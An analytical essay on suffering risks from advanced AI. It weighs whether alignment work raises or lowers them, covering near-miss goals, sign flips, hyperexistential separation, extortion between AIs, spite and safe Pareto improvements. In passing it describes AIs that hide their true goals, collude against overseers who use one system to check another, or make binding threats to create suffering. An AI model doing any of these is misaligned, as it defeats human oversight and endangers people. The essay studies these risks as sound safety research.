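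MichaelStJules accepted the distinction but doubted that it holds up in practice. Research on inferring human values from behaviour may help somebody build an ambitious system later, even if safety researchers conclude that building one is unwise. People with different ethical views will also make different trade-offs between failures, and MichaelStJules thought they were unlikely to reach a justified consensus. Byrnes had also said that he was not sure anyone still worked on ambitious value alignment, but later called this an overstatement. The thread was mainly about whether safety work could make s-risks worse, which is a separate question from whether it duplicates specialist work.

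The dispute over the "substantially the same" claim was partly about what counts as AI safety. One commenter argued that if safety researchers cared only about s-risks, their priorities would be closer to those of CLR, which concentrated on conflict scenarios that got far less attention elsewhere in AI safety. The person who made the original claim answered that they had been thinking of a narrower set of technical problems, which left out most work on conflict. They also thought that a world more concerned about s-risks would put more effort into ordinary technical safety too.

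In another reply, a commenter found some of Byrnes's arguments convincing and warned against inferring too much from what CLR works on, because groups often differ more in their empirical beliefs than in their values. But they thought that alignment researchers who took s-risks extremely seriously would spend more than 10% of their time on how alignment schemes could fail. These researchers would look especially for failures that could change an AI's goals into ones that produce something worse than extinction.

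The claim that the work would be "substantially the same" could be true of AI safety as a whole and still leave plenty for specialists to do. If concern for s-risks would change only a tenth of the work of the roughly 600 technical researchers at AI safety organisations, the difference would equal the work of about 60 people, which is more than the whole specialist field.

Later developments support each side on different topics. Groups focused on multi-agent alignment have very few technical staff, which fits the reply about conflict. But some of CLR's recent experiments resemble work at AI companies, which fits the original claim.

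Better evidence could come from asking s-risk specialists and mainstream researchers to separately rank the same fifty anonymised project proposals by how much they want the work done. If the two rankings mostly agreed, the claim would look right for projects of that kind. If they disagreed, the organisers would need to find out whether different values or different beliefs were responsible, for instance by comparing only people who gave similar probabilities to conflict between AI systems. They could also count how many of a sample of published safety papers examine failures worse than extinction. Neither exercise would cost much, and the results would help a funder choose between CLR and a mainstream group.

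### When two groups pay for the same thing

Both groups may want much of the same work, but that doesn't mean both should pay for it. Economists have studied this problem as the private provision of public goods. A public good benefits everyone who values it, whoever pays, and reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe is an example.

*On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) sets out the standard model of voluntary giving to a public good. Each person divides their wealth between private consumption and a gift to the public good. The amount of the good, G, is the sum of all the gifts. Each person chooses the gift that suits them best, treating everyone else's gifts as fixed. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody would gain by changing only their own gift.

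In this model, other people's gifts work much like extra income. A person with wealth w, when others give G₋ᵢ, can choose any combination of private consumption and public good worth w + G₋ᵢ in total, except that they cannot take back what others gave. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* that moving wealth between contributors changes neither the total amount of the good nor anyone's private consumption, provided that nobody loses more than they were giving. Each contributor changes their gift by exactly the amount of wealth they gained or lost. By the same logic, if a government taxes contributors by a dollar and spends it on the good, private gifts fall by a dollar.

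According to the model, when a large group already funds something that both groups value, a small group should usually spend its money on what the large group will not fund. Suppose the large group would spend 30 cents of any extra dollar of income on general AI safety, which both groups value. If the small group gives a dollar to AI safety, the large group wants the total to rise by only 30 cents, so it cuts its own giving by 70 cents. If the small group withdraws a dollar, the large group adds 70 cents. The small group can therefore move a dollar to something that only it values, such as research on threats between AI systems, while general AI safety loses only 30 cents.

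The model assumes that gifts add up (r = 1 in the terms used above), so a dollar has the same effect whoever gives it. If the large group's work instead complements the small group's, a specialist who moves away may leave just when their work has become most useful.

The advice can also fail because the large group responds to the small group's move. *Models with Two or More Public Goods* (Cornes and Itaya, 2004) analyzes a case with two funders and two public goods, X and Y. Both funders value both goods, but the first prefers X and the second prefers Y. The first funder's utility is c × X² × Y and the second's is c × X × Y², where c is the money that funder keeps for other purposes.

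To put the example in dollars, suppose the funder who prefers X has $80 million and the funder who prefers Y has $20 million. In equilibrium, the large funder spends $44.4 million on X and $13.3 million on Y, while the small funder spends $8.9 million, all on Y. If the small funder then receives another $5 million and spends $4.4 million of it on Y, the large funder cuts its spending on Y by $3.3 million, moves $2.2 million of that to X, and keeps the rest for other purposes. Total spending on Y rises by only $1.1 million, a quarter of what the small funder added.

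If the two funders start with $60 million and $40 million, the large one spends nothing on Y. If the small funder then gets another $5 million, it spends $3.3 million of that on Y, and total spending on Y rises by the full $3.3 million because the large funder has no spending there to cut. Moving to a neglected topic is therefore safest when the larger field spends nothing on it. A topic that the larger field values and funds a little can be a worse choice than it looks, because the larger field may cut its funding in response.

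This is a practical concern for CLR, which shares several funders with mainstream AI safety. If a new donor gives CLR $200,000, one of these funders might reduce its next grant to CLR and spend the difference on mainstream AI safety. The new donor would then have partly funded that work without meaning to. The simplest precaution is to ask the existing funders what they would do.

Real donors seem to react much less than the model predicts. Studies cited in *Differentiated Public Goods* (Chung, 2024) found that each extra dollar of government support for charitable activities reduced private giving by only 5 to 28 cents. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that the model also implies that almost nobody gives in a large economy, and concluded that donors must have motives besides altruism. One is the satisfaction of giving, which another person's gift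 does not replace. Researchers probably have a similar motive, since they rarely abandon a project they enjoy just because somebody else has funded it.

These estimates measure how private donors respond to government spending. A professional grantmaker who reads other funders' plans may react more strongly. Funders also often know little about each other's budgets, and Barbieri and Malueg show that with private information, each dollar given can reduce other funders' giving by less than a dollar, exactly a dollar or more than a dollar.

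Another reason reactions are weak, according to Chung, is that people care about different public goods. In one example, two people each need both goods, but in different proportions. Each pays only for the good that limits their own benefit, and together they provide as much as an ideal planner would choose. Chung admits the example is extreme. If several people share the same preferences, they again rely on each other to contribute. Specialist groups could have this problem among themselves, with each leaving a shared task to the others.

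Finally, the large group may fund something that only resembles what the small group wanted. A specialist group might stop testing models for malicious traits because AI companies have started testing for them. If the companies test mainly for behaviour that harms their customers, they may miss a model's willingness to carry out threats against other AI systems. The two testing programmes could still look much the same from outside.

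A mistake of this kind can reverse the decision. Suppose 10 specialists work on a shared topic and another 10 work on a topic that nobody else studies. Returns are logarithmic for both, and a given proportional increase in effort does five times as much good on the shared topic. If 2,000 outsiders work in the larger field and the overlap share is 5%, relevant effort on the shared topic equals 110 specialists. An extra specialist there does 5 ÷ 110, or about 0.05 units of good, compared with 1 ÷ 10, or 0.1 units, on the other topic. The next specialist should therefore go to the neglected topic. If the true overlap share is 1%, relevant effort on the shared topic equals 30 specialists. An extra specialist there would do about 0.17 units of good, and the group should stay on the shared topic.

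## Checking whether the larger field's progress could increase suffering risks

The calculations so far assume that outside work does no harm, whether it replaces specialist work or complements it. That may be wrong for AI alignment, because an AI that almost shares human values could cause more suffering than one with completely different values. The growth of AI safety might therefore be worsening one source of s-risk.

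### How a near miss could occur

Many approaches to alignment involve teaching an AI what humans care about. DiGiovanni points out that this makes suffering highly relevant to the AI's decisions, so a training error could more easily produce an AI that tries to increase it. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering. In the standard example, an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible might kill everyone for raw materials, but its goal doesn't depend on whether other minds are happy or miserable.

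Brian Tomasik gives two examples in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. In SignFlip, engineers give an AI a perfect description of human values, V, and tell it to maximise V. A cosmic ray then flips a bit in the computer, and the AI maximises −V instead, filling every galaxy it can reach with torment. In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of happiness is slightly wrong, and the creatures have something like severe depression or anxiety. Their suffering would be far less concentrated than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause it.

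Tomasik regards SignFlip as a toy example that error-correcting memory and independent checks could probably prevent. But sign errors do happen: DiGiovanni cites a case in which OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, and a bug trained it to produce such text instead. This shows that a small mistake can reverse a goal, but not that the mistake would go undetected in tests of a much more powerful system.

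Tomasik argues that near misses would hardly ever happen if nobody did alignment research, because developers would not be aiming at human values at all. They would not happen under perfect alignment either. The risk peaks somewhere in between, like tax revenue on the Laffer curve. More alignment research therefore raises the risk before the peak and lowers it after, and nobody knows which side of the peak the field is on.

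This curve leaves out every other source of suffering, and Tomasik is unsure whether near misses are worse overall than other outcomes. An AI that gets human values mostly right may avoid the most extreme agony, while a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to avoid simulating animals in unbearable pain if the simulations helped it make plans. But something like SignFlip could be bad enough to outweigh everything else even at a very low probability.

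The essay makes a rough calculation, assuming that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could physically contain. An AI that minimises suffering could then prevent at most that millionth, whereas an AI whose goal was reversed by a sign flip would create the full amount. Giving an AI the goal of reducing suffering would therefore do more harm than good, in expectation, if the chance of a sign flip exceeded one in a million.

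This result is uncomfortable for suffering-focused researchers, but leaving their values out of an AI would not help much in SignFlip, because a classical utilitarian, who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, has the same worst outcome as someone who cares only about suffering. Suffering-focused values might even be safer in MisconfiguredMinds, since an AI that held them would not try to fill the universe with happy creatures. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic but still suspects that concern for suffering among people who can research these questions does good.

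### Hyperexistential separation

Another response is to design AI so that no small error can produce the worst outcomes. Yudkowsky (2017), an early alignment researcher, proposed this as a basic principle of alignment in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. He proposed keeping an AI's design far from any design that would lead to a hyperexistential risk, which he defines as an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips.

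An AI that maximises V violates the principle, because reversing one sign turns it into an AI that maximises −V. Even if the sign never flips, the most effective threat against such an AI, if it gives in to extortion, is to bring about whatever V ranks lowest. This gives other agents a reason to threaten astronomical suffering.

One apparent safeguard against sign flips and extortion is to give the AI the goal U = V + W, where V is the intended goal and W makes a harmless event, such as the existence of a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it, the worst thing that can happen. An AI with a flipped sign would then fill the universe with such paper rather than with suffering, and extortionists would threaten to print the paper rather than to cause suffering. Yudkowsky thinks this would fail because the AI would realise that nobody would bring about the event unless its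 goals singled it out, so it would remove W when it designed its successor.

Yudkowsky prefers to leave a complete account of human values out of early AI systems, especially the parts that identify fates worse than death. These systems would do limited tasks and avoid large effects on the world that their operators had not approved. If a system's goal were then reversed, it would not aim for anything worse than turning the world into paperclips. People labeling the training examples could help by giving death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad".

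This kind of safety margin is realistic only because most simple goals for an AI lead to a universe without people rather than one full of tortured people. Designers can therefore stay far from the worst outcomes while still working on a very capable system. They can't stay far from ordinary existential risks, because any AI powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe is close to one that could destroy the world.

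Language models make the proposal harder to carry out. They learn from human writing, so they contain a lot of information about what people find worse than death. Developers would have to keep this information out of a model's goals rather than out of the model altogether, and current methods may not separate the two cleanly. Separation also protects better against sign flips and threats than against an AI that tries to make minds happy but is wrong about what happiness is. Limiting an AI to approved tasks would help with both kinds of risk, but companies may not want to sell such a limited product.

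### Byrnes's dartboard

In the EA Forum thread that MichaelStJules started in 2021, Steven Byrnes compared alignment to throwing a dart. The bullseye, a future of peace and prosperity, has a high positive score. Some areas of the board have very negative scores, because an AI with goals vaguely like those its programmers intended could create an s-risk. A dart that misses the board scores zero, since a paperclip maximiser's goals probably have nothing to do with suffering.

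Safety research could increase s-risks if most AIs would otherwise end up with goals far from what their developers intend, because it could bring those goals close to the intended ones without getting them right. Byrnes thinks that AIs will end up with roughly the right goals even if nobody works on long-term safety, because everyone who builds an AI wants it to do what they intend, and the obvious techniques are good enough to get that close. In that case, safety research mostly brings roughly right goals closer to the intended ones, which reduces s-risks.

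Byrnes acknowledged that this depends on the kind of AI. Some researchers expect training to produce an AI that hides its real goals, and those goals could be almost random even after a reasonable effort to align it. Language models partly support Byrnes's view, because they learn human concepts from their training data whether or not a safety researcher is involved. But an AI can have a concept of suffering without having a goal that involves it.

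MichaelStJules doubted both parts of the argument. AI goals lie on a continuum, so if moving them closer to human values increases s-risks when they are far away, it could also do so when they are already close. An AI that shares more human values may take more interest in sentient beings, create more of them, and come into conflict with other agents. Byrnes agreed that an AI with the full range of human values would have two extra sources of s-risk, sign errors and threats from other AIs, but still expected alignment research to reduce s-risks on balance.

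Much of the remaining disagreement was about how to act under uncertainty. Byrnes compared safety researchers to a team that studies the rules of a new board game before playing. The team may come up with some bad ideas, but it should still beat a team that threw the rulebook away. MichaelStJules replied that planning might not help in expectation under deep enough uncertainty, particularly when researchers publish their ideas and people with other priorities use them.

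Byrnes and MichaelStJules ended up closer than they started, both accepting that some safety publications are harmless on any plausible view and that others could backfire on some views. Byrnes put most technical work in the harmless group, while MichaelStJules seemed to put almost none of it there. A specialist group can apply this distinction to one project at a time without settling their disagreement.

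### Preventing extinction and preventing suffering

MichaelStJules also pointed out that most safety work that reduces s-risks makes human extinction less likely, which would be a worry even if near misses were impossible. Astronomical suffering can occur in more futures if humans survive and settle space, whereas there might be none if an indifferent AI killed everyone and had no other agents to deal with.

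Whether this makes survival worse depends on what the AI would do after humans were gone. The Center on Long-Term Risk noted in 2016 that outcomes in which humanity goes extinct could differ tremendously in how much suffering they contain. An AI that wiped out humanity might run simulations full of suffering minds or fight other AIs. Surviving humans would have a chance to notice such a disaster and stop it.

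Progress in alignment might also increase s-risks. DiGiovanni warns that an AI aligned with human values could be especially inclined to spread sentient life without preventing the suffering in it, and that alignment could give malevolent people control over a powerful technology. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) also argues that some influential alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (jonleighton and david-veldran, EA Forum, 2026) treats AI aligned with flawed human values as a separate category of risk. DiGiovanni concludes that alignment work is unlikely to clearly reduce s-risks across the range of plausible assumptions.

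None of this is a good reason to oppose efforts to prevent extinction. Almost everyone else wants those efforts to succeed, and DiGiovanni points out that groups with different values can waste resources by working against each other. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that many interventions can substantially change the long-term future in ways other than reducing existential risk. Suffering-focused researchers can concentrate on those that improve the futures in which humans survive, without trying to change the odds of survival.

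### How one percentage point can decide the answer

Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI will turn out badly misaligned, a near miss or aligned, and that alignment progress reduces the chance of bad misalignment from 60% to 40%. The overall effect is sensitive to how the chances of the other two outcomes change, and the table compares two possibilities.

| Outcome | Chance of an s-risk if it occurs | Before progress | After, with near misses at 15% | After, with near misses at 14% |
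|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly misaligned | 0.5% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Near miss | 2% | 10% | 15% | 14% |
| Aligned | 0.1% | 30% | 45% | 46% |
| **Total s-risk** | | **0.530%** | **0.545%** | **0.526%** |

Before the alignment progress, the total is (0.60 × 0.5%) + (0.10 × 2%) + (0.30 × 0.1%) = 0.530%. It rises to 0.545% if near misses become 15% likely but falls to 0.526% if they become 14% likely, so whether the progress did harm depends on a difference of one percentage point.

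More generally, let b, n and a be the chances of an s-risk from a badly misaligned, near-miss and aligned AI. Of the probability that moves away from bad misalignment, some share goes to near misses and the rest to alignment. If n is the largest of the three, total risk rises when the share that goes to near misses exceeds

(b − a) ÷ (n − a).

With the numbers above, this threshold is 0.4 ÷ 1.9, or about 21%. In the harmful case, 5 of the 20 percentage points go to near misses, or 25%. In the beneficial case, 4 do, or 20%.

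The threshold changes a lot under other reasonable assumptions. Counting probabilities treats all s-risks as equally bad, but a SignFlip future would be far worse than most. The threshold would fall to about 7% if an s-risk from a near miss involved three times as much suffering as the others, and rise to about 71% if it involved a third as much because the AI had learned to avoid extreme agony.

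The worry about extinction corresponds to a very low b. If a badly misaligned AI usually leaves an empty universe, b might be only 0.05%. Moving 20 percentage points of AIs straight from badly misaligned to aligned would then raise total risk from 0.26% to 0.27%. Byrnes's view corresponds to a different starting point, where hardly any AIs are badly misaligned. If 70% of AIs would be near misses and 30% aligned, and progress changes this to 55% and 45%, total risk falls from 1.43% to about 1.15%. Alignment research is clearly good in that case, but near misses account for almost all the remaining risk.

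### Gloor's case for a package

Lukas Gloor, who used to work at CLR, argues that suffering-focused researchers don't need to estimate these probabilities to within one percentage point, which nobody can do. He accepts that alignment progress could turn distant misses into near ones, but gives two reasons why it matters less than it seems whether that progress raises or lowers s-risks overall. AI companies would try to align their systems even if every researcher motivated by effective altruism stopped, so any harmful side effects would still be a concern. And because the effect on s-risks is indirect and could go either way, it is probably smaller than the effect of measures aimed at s-risks directly.

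Gloor therefore proposes that people who care about the long-term future should support a package of work that aims for successful alignment and reduces s-risks on net. In the worked example, alignment progress raised total risk by 0.015 percentage points, and near misses contributed 0.30 points of the new total. A safeguard that prevented just 5% of the s-risks from near misses would cancel the increase. If those s-risks were three times as bad as the others, the safeguard would have to prevent about 24% of them.

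A better safeguard could even turn alignment progress from harmful to beneficial. Suppose it halves the chance of an s-risk from a near miss, from 2% to 1%. Total risk is then 0.430% without further alignment progress and 0.395% with it, even in the case where near misses become 15% likely. The two kinds of work are therefore complements in a stronger sense than the earlier formulas allowed.

The evidence supports Gloor's claim about companies. Arb Research's annual survey of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on adjusting models by optimising their outputs. Most of the industry funds this work, and most large AI developers have teams doing it. A few suffering-focused researchers could not stop it even if they wanted to.

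The claim about the size of the effect is weaker. Suppose alignment progress is equally likely to raise or lower total risk by 0.1 points. Its expected effect is zero, but its actual effect is as large as that of the safeguard that halves near-miss risk in the original 60/10/30 case. Learning which it does could be valuable to anyone who can change the field's course. Gloor says avoiding such questions works best when targeted safeguards will be reasonably effective and more research on the question has little value. The second condition probably holds for a group of ten people, but it is less likely to hold for a funder that gives hundreds of millions of dollars a year and can choose between approaches to alignment.

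The package also has to exist. Money for alignment is plentiful, but it only reduces s-risks on net if somebody builds the safeguards too.

### What alignment researchers do about near misses

Very few people seem to be building them. The *Shallow review* has about 800 links, but none of its research agendas is devoted to near misses. The accompanying website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, sorts agendas by the problem they could help to solve. It lists 24 under the difficulty of specifying human values, where small errors could be catastrophic, and three under the problem that humanlike goals may not be safe. Neither category distinguishes errors that would kill everyone from errors that would lead to something worse.

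The survey could have missed a small project or private work at a company, because its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and relied on public information. But other sources suggest a similar lack of attention. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a general overview of AI risks, covers s-risks only in a note marked as optional.

Some mainstream work that isn't about near misses might still reduce the risk from them. The survey lists six agendas that are relevant to corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. A corrigible AI with a flipped goal might let its operators fix the mistake. Work on "mild optimisation", which tries to make an AI settle for a good enough result, could limit the damage from a goal that is slightly wrong. Another popular approach is now to write detailed descriptions of values and train models to follow them. This could prevent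 near misses by making the values more accurate, but it could also increase the risk by bringing models closer to the kind of design Yudkowsky warned about.

The closest specialist work is the *Model Persona Research Agenda* from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which deals with how traits such as sadism, spite and punitiveness arise in language models. CLR used to concentrate on suffering caused by conflict, but the agenda now also covers AIs that want to create suffering for other reasons. CLR would rather a misaligned AI were indifferent to people than malicious, which is close to the reasoning behind hyperexistential separation.

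This work may also avoid the trade-off with extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* says that preventing malicious personas "likely reduces both x-risk [existential risk] and s-risk". Emergent misalignment is some evidence that such personas are a real problem. But a near miss doesn't require malice. A well-meaning model could still create MisconfiguredMinds, and a test for sadism would not catch it.

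The Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) other research agenda is about safe Pareto improvements, so neither of its two agendas is specifically about near misses. In 2025, CLR planned to study how its own interventions could backfire, partly through the one conceptual researcher it hoped to hire. That is useful, but it is a very small effort compared with the alignment work of hundreds of people, which might make near misses more likely.

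### The value of a safeguard

A safeguard against near misses becomes more valuable whenever near misses become more likely, even if alignment progress reduces s-risks overall. In the worked example, halving the chance that a near miss leads to an s-risk prevents 0.10 percentage points of risk before the alignment progress. Afterward, it prevents 0.15 points if near misses become 15% likely and 0.14 points if they become 14% likely. Total risk falls in the 14% case, but the safeguard still prevents 40% more risk than before. A specialist group can therefore decide to work on safeguards without first determining whether alignment research does more good than harm.

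In the logarithmic formula, this is an increase in k, the good done by a given proportional increase in effort. If k rises by 50% while relevant effort on near misses grows from 10 people to 12, one more specialist does 25% more good than before. If relevant effort doubles instead, one more specialist does 25% less good. The lack of mainstream work on near misses makes the smaller growth more plausible, at least for now.

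The case for near-miss research isn't strong enough to justify moving a whole team to it. The research has hardly any track record, and nobody has shown that a safeguard can remove even 5% of the risk. A project of a few months would be a reasonable start. Researchers could train small models on goals that are correct, slightly wrong or unrelated to human values, and compare how much simulated harm the models cause. They could also ask AI companies how their training code would catch a reversed reward. If slightly wrong goals turned out no more harmful than unrelated ones, the case for near-miss safeguards would be weaker, and the team could move on after only a few months of work.

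## Conflict between AI systems: what mainstream research covers and what it leaves

Unlike a near miss, which starts with an error in one AI's goals, conflict could cause vast suffering even if every AI had exactly the goals its developers intended. Different developers want different things, and their AIs may fail to compromise. Aligning individual systems would therefore not remove this source of s-risk.

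### How conflict could cause suffering

Suppose AI A wants resources controlled by AI B, which cares about sentient minds. A can threaten to create billions of suffering minds unless B hands them over. If B gives in, A has no reason to carry out the threat. The suffering occurs if A has bound itself to carry out its threats and B has bound itself to refuse them. Both have a motive to bind themselves, since a binding threat is easier to believe and an AI that never gives in is a poor target for threats.

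Bargaining can also fail without a threat of this kind. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If verifying what the other has done takes time, both may lock in the demand before either finds out, and then they have to fight. An AI could promise to back down if the demands turned out to be incompatible, but it might worry that others would exploit the promise by demanding more.

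A spiteful AI might not want a settlement in the first place. Let A's utility be

u_A − s × u_B,

where u_A and u_B are what A and B each get and s measures A's spite. Say that a settlement gives each of them 5, while a war gives A 3 and B −10. An A with no spite prefers the settlement. If s is 0.2, A values the settlement at 5 − 1 = 4 and the war at 3 + 2 = 5, so it prefers the war, and better bargaining would not change its mind.

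### What multi-agent research studied in 2025 and 2026

Developers mostly test AI systems in isolation, though the systems increasingly deal with one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the resulting risks into three failure modes. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals end up with an outcome they could all have improved on. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market. The paper also describes seven factors that make such failures more likely. Two are closely relevant to s-risks: commitment problems, where agents struggle to make promises that others trust, and selection pressures, where the way people train and choose agents favours harmful behaviour.

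The paper's 44 authors include researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Their taxonomy covers almost everything that worries s-risk specialists. It lists extortion under "conflict", mistaken commitments under "commitment problems", and bad dispositions that arise from competition under "selection pressures". But the "conflict" category also includes lawsuits and overfishing, so a project can count as conflict research without dealing with threats.

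The paper's experiments mostly concern these milder cases. In one, a model trained on American driving rules and another trained on Indian rules failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles in 77.5% of simulations, compared with 5% for models without the special training. In another, 15 language models managed shared resources such as a fishery, and even the most advanced avoided a collapse only 54% of the time. In a third, models controlled eight simulated countries, and all five models tested showed some escalation. The passage on extortion describes how threats might arise, for instance if one AI hacks another to limit its resources, but reports no comparable test.

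Specialists can most safely leave coordination failure to others. Hammond and colleagues expect it mainly where one person or company uses several agents for the same task, so sellers will lose customers if their agents get in each other's way. More capable agents should also coordinate better, whereas conflict and collusion could get worse as capabilities improve.

Mainstream safety researchers have their own reason to prevent collusion. Some proposals for safer AI use one system to check another, and these fail if the systems cooperate against their overseers. Hammond and colleagues list research on detecting collusion, reducing it and measuring its effect on these proposals.

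Researchers now also routinely test whether language models cooperate. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The models faced 240 standard strategies and did at least as well as the best of them.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests caution about high cooperation scores. The larger models cooperated nearly all the time when the moves were named "Cooperate" and "Defect", whatever the payoffs. Renaming the moves "Circle" and "Square" made all four models switch to an erratic mixture of the two. A high score may show only that a model recognises a famous game. Specialists can use this finding to design their own tests without repeating the study.

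### New money for multi-agent safety

The larger field also has a new source of funding. In June, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a call for proposals worth up to $10 million. DeepMind's partners are the foundation Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Google.org also supports the call. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, applicants could ask for up to $300,000 or up to $1 million, depending on the tier. The full $10 million would pay for 10 projects at the higher limit or 33 at the lower one.

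Schmidt Sciences expects market forces to solve some of the problems and wants the call to fund work on the others. A specialist group should choose its own projects in a similar way, but the funders are concerned with different gaps. University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*, a summary for applicants, lists the subjects as emergent behaviour, collective risks, coordination, and tools for monitoring and governing groups of agents. A project on extortion could fit that description, though it doesn't single extortion out.

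Work on commitments is further along. ARIA's Scaling Trust programme funds open-source security software, new ways to anchor trust in the physical world, and tests of multi-agent systems under attack. ARIA hopes that agents will make it much cheaper to negotiate and enforce agreements. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies a different route to commitment, in which players submit programs that can read each other's code. Its benchmark contains more than 230 human-written programs and tests whether language models can predict how cooperatively the programs will behave.

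This research deals mainly with whether AIs can make binding agreements, and much less with which commitments they should make. Tools that make agreements binding could also make threats binding. If ARIA's programme succeeds, somebody will need to work out how an AI should respond when another AI has irreversibly committed itself to a threat.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) are the specialists' main proposal for making such conflicts less destructive. In the simplest example, two AIs agree in advance that if bargaining breaks down, they will simulate the war they would have fought and abide by the result. The illustrative payoffs below are for a dispute over a resource worth 100.

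| Who wins | Payoffs from a real war (A, B) | Payoffs from a simulated war (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40, −60 | 100, 0 |
| B | −60, 40 | 0, 100 |

The winner is the same in both columns, and each AI is better off by 60 whoever wins. A and B therefore don't need to agree on which of them is stronger or what division would be fair. Disagreements about fairness can make ordinary peace proposals fail.

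However, the AIs must keep bargaining as if a real war would follow. If A has a 60% chance of winning, a real war is worth 0 to it on average, so it would accept an even split worth 50. A simulated war is worth 60 to A, so A might refuse the split. B would then get 40 on average instead of 50, so it would reject the arrangement if it foresaw this.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) avoid this problem by improving every outcome of a game without changing its incentives. In their example, two players can each dare or swerve. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing, so player 2 would never do it without an agreement. The players agree to each write "dare" or "swerve" as a token, and the two tokens determine what they actually do and pay.

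| Tokens (player 1, player 2) | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, which moves it halfway to 5. This halves every difference between payoffs, so each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before and should play the same way. If player 1 dares and player 2 swerves, player 2 really concedes and player 1 gives back 3 of its 8. If both dare, they fight with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, so each gets an average of (5/12 × −9) + (7/12 × 3) = −2.

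Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show that SPIs exist in more games if players can pay each other or destroy some of their own payoff. If players can also sell outsiders a contract tied to the result, an SPI exists in essentially every game that isn't constant-sum (where the payoffs always add up to the same total).

Another kind of SPI is a surrogate goal, which resembles the harmless piece of paper that Yudkowsky considered and rejected. An AI gives its successor a new goal, such as preventing a harmless event, and the successor concedes to threats against that goal as readily as to threats against its original one. If the new threats are also slightly easier to carry out, the threatener should prefer them. Any threat the threatener carries out then causes a harmless event instead of suffering.

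Very few people work on SPIs. A November 2026 paper by Sauerberg and Oesterheld cites earlier SPI research by only six people, at least four of whom have worked at CLR or held a fellowship there. There are some signs of outside interest. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026) featured a seminar on SPIs in March, though the speaker was Sauerberg, a former CLR fellow. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies SPIs to choosing the rules under which other people interact, which might appeal to economists with no interest in s-risks.

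### Why capable AIs might not use them

If SPIs make everyone better off, capable AIs might discover and adopt them without help. DiGiovanni thinks this is likely, but not overwhelmingly so. This limits what the research can achieve. If AIs would adopt SPIs by default in 90% of the conflicts where SPIs could help, research could affect at most the other 10%.

An AI or its developers could rule out SPIs by accident. For example, a company might forbid its AI to change its own values without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult anyone. A surrogate goal may also work only if the AI adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments.

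An AI might also refuse an SPI because it expects the other side to demand more once war is less destructive, as in the simulated-war example, or because it wants to look aggressive. Or the two sides might each insist on a different SPI, which recreates the original bargaining problem.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé, shows that under certain conditions each AI in its model would prefer to submit a program that bargains as usual but searches for a better outcome if bargaining fails. The proof assumes that the AIs commit at the same time, can verify how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances, and don't expect to be punished for using such programs. Real AIs may not meet these conditions, and DiGiovanni wants to find out which of the conditions matter.

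Promoting SPIs could also make conflict worse. Suppose an AI would normally demand 50% of a resource but demands 60% because it expects any war to be a simulation. If the other AI demands 50% and refuses to simulate, the demands add up to more than 100% and a real war follows. To prevent this, some researchers want an AI's demands to be the same as if it had known all along that the other side would refuse, a condition DiGiovanni calls foreknowledge independence. A weaker condition, participation independence, requires only that the AI's demands don't depend on whether the other side takes part. The AI in this example could satisfy it by demanding 60% in both cases.

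CLR tests for narrow and obvious mistakes, such as hasty commitments that rule out SPIs, because training a model to bargain differently could have large unintended effects. This precaution is sensible while researchers still disagree about which condition is necessary. A specialist group that persuaded a company to train its models to expect SPIs, without also fixing the models' demands, might increase the risk it was trying to reduce.

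### Does training on competitive games produce spite?

SPIs offer less protection against spiteful AIs. An AI with spite s will reject an SPI if s times the other side's gain exceeds its own gain. Suppose carrying out a threat would leave A 2 units worse off and B 100 units worse off. A harmless substitute would avoid both losses, so A would reject it if s were greater than 0.02. Carrying out the threats that s-risk researchers fear most may well harm the threatener very little, so even slight spite could be enough for it to reject an SPI.

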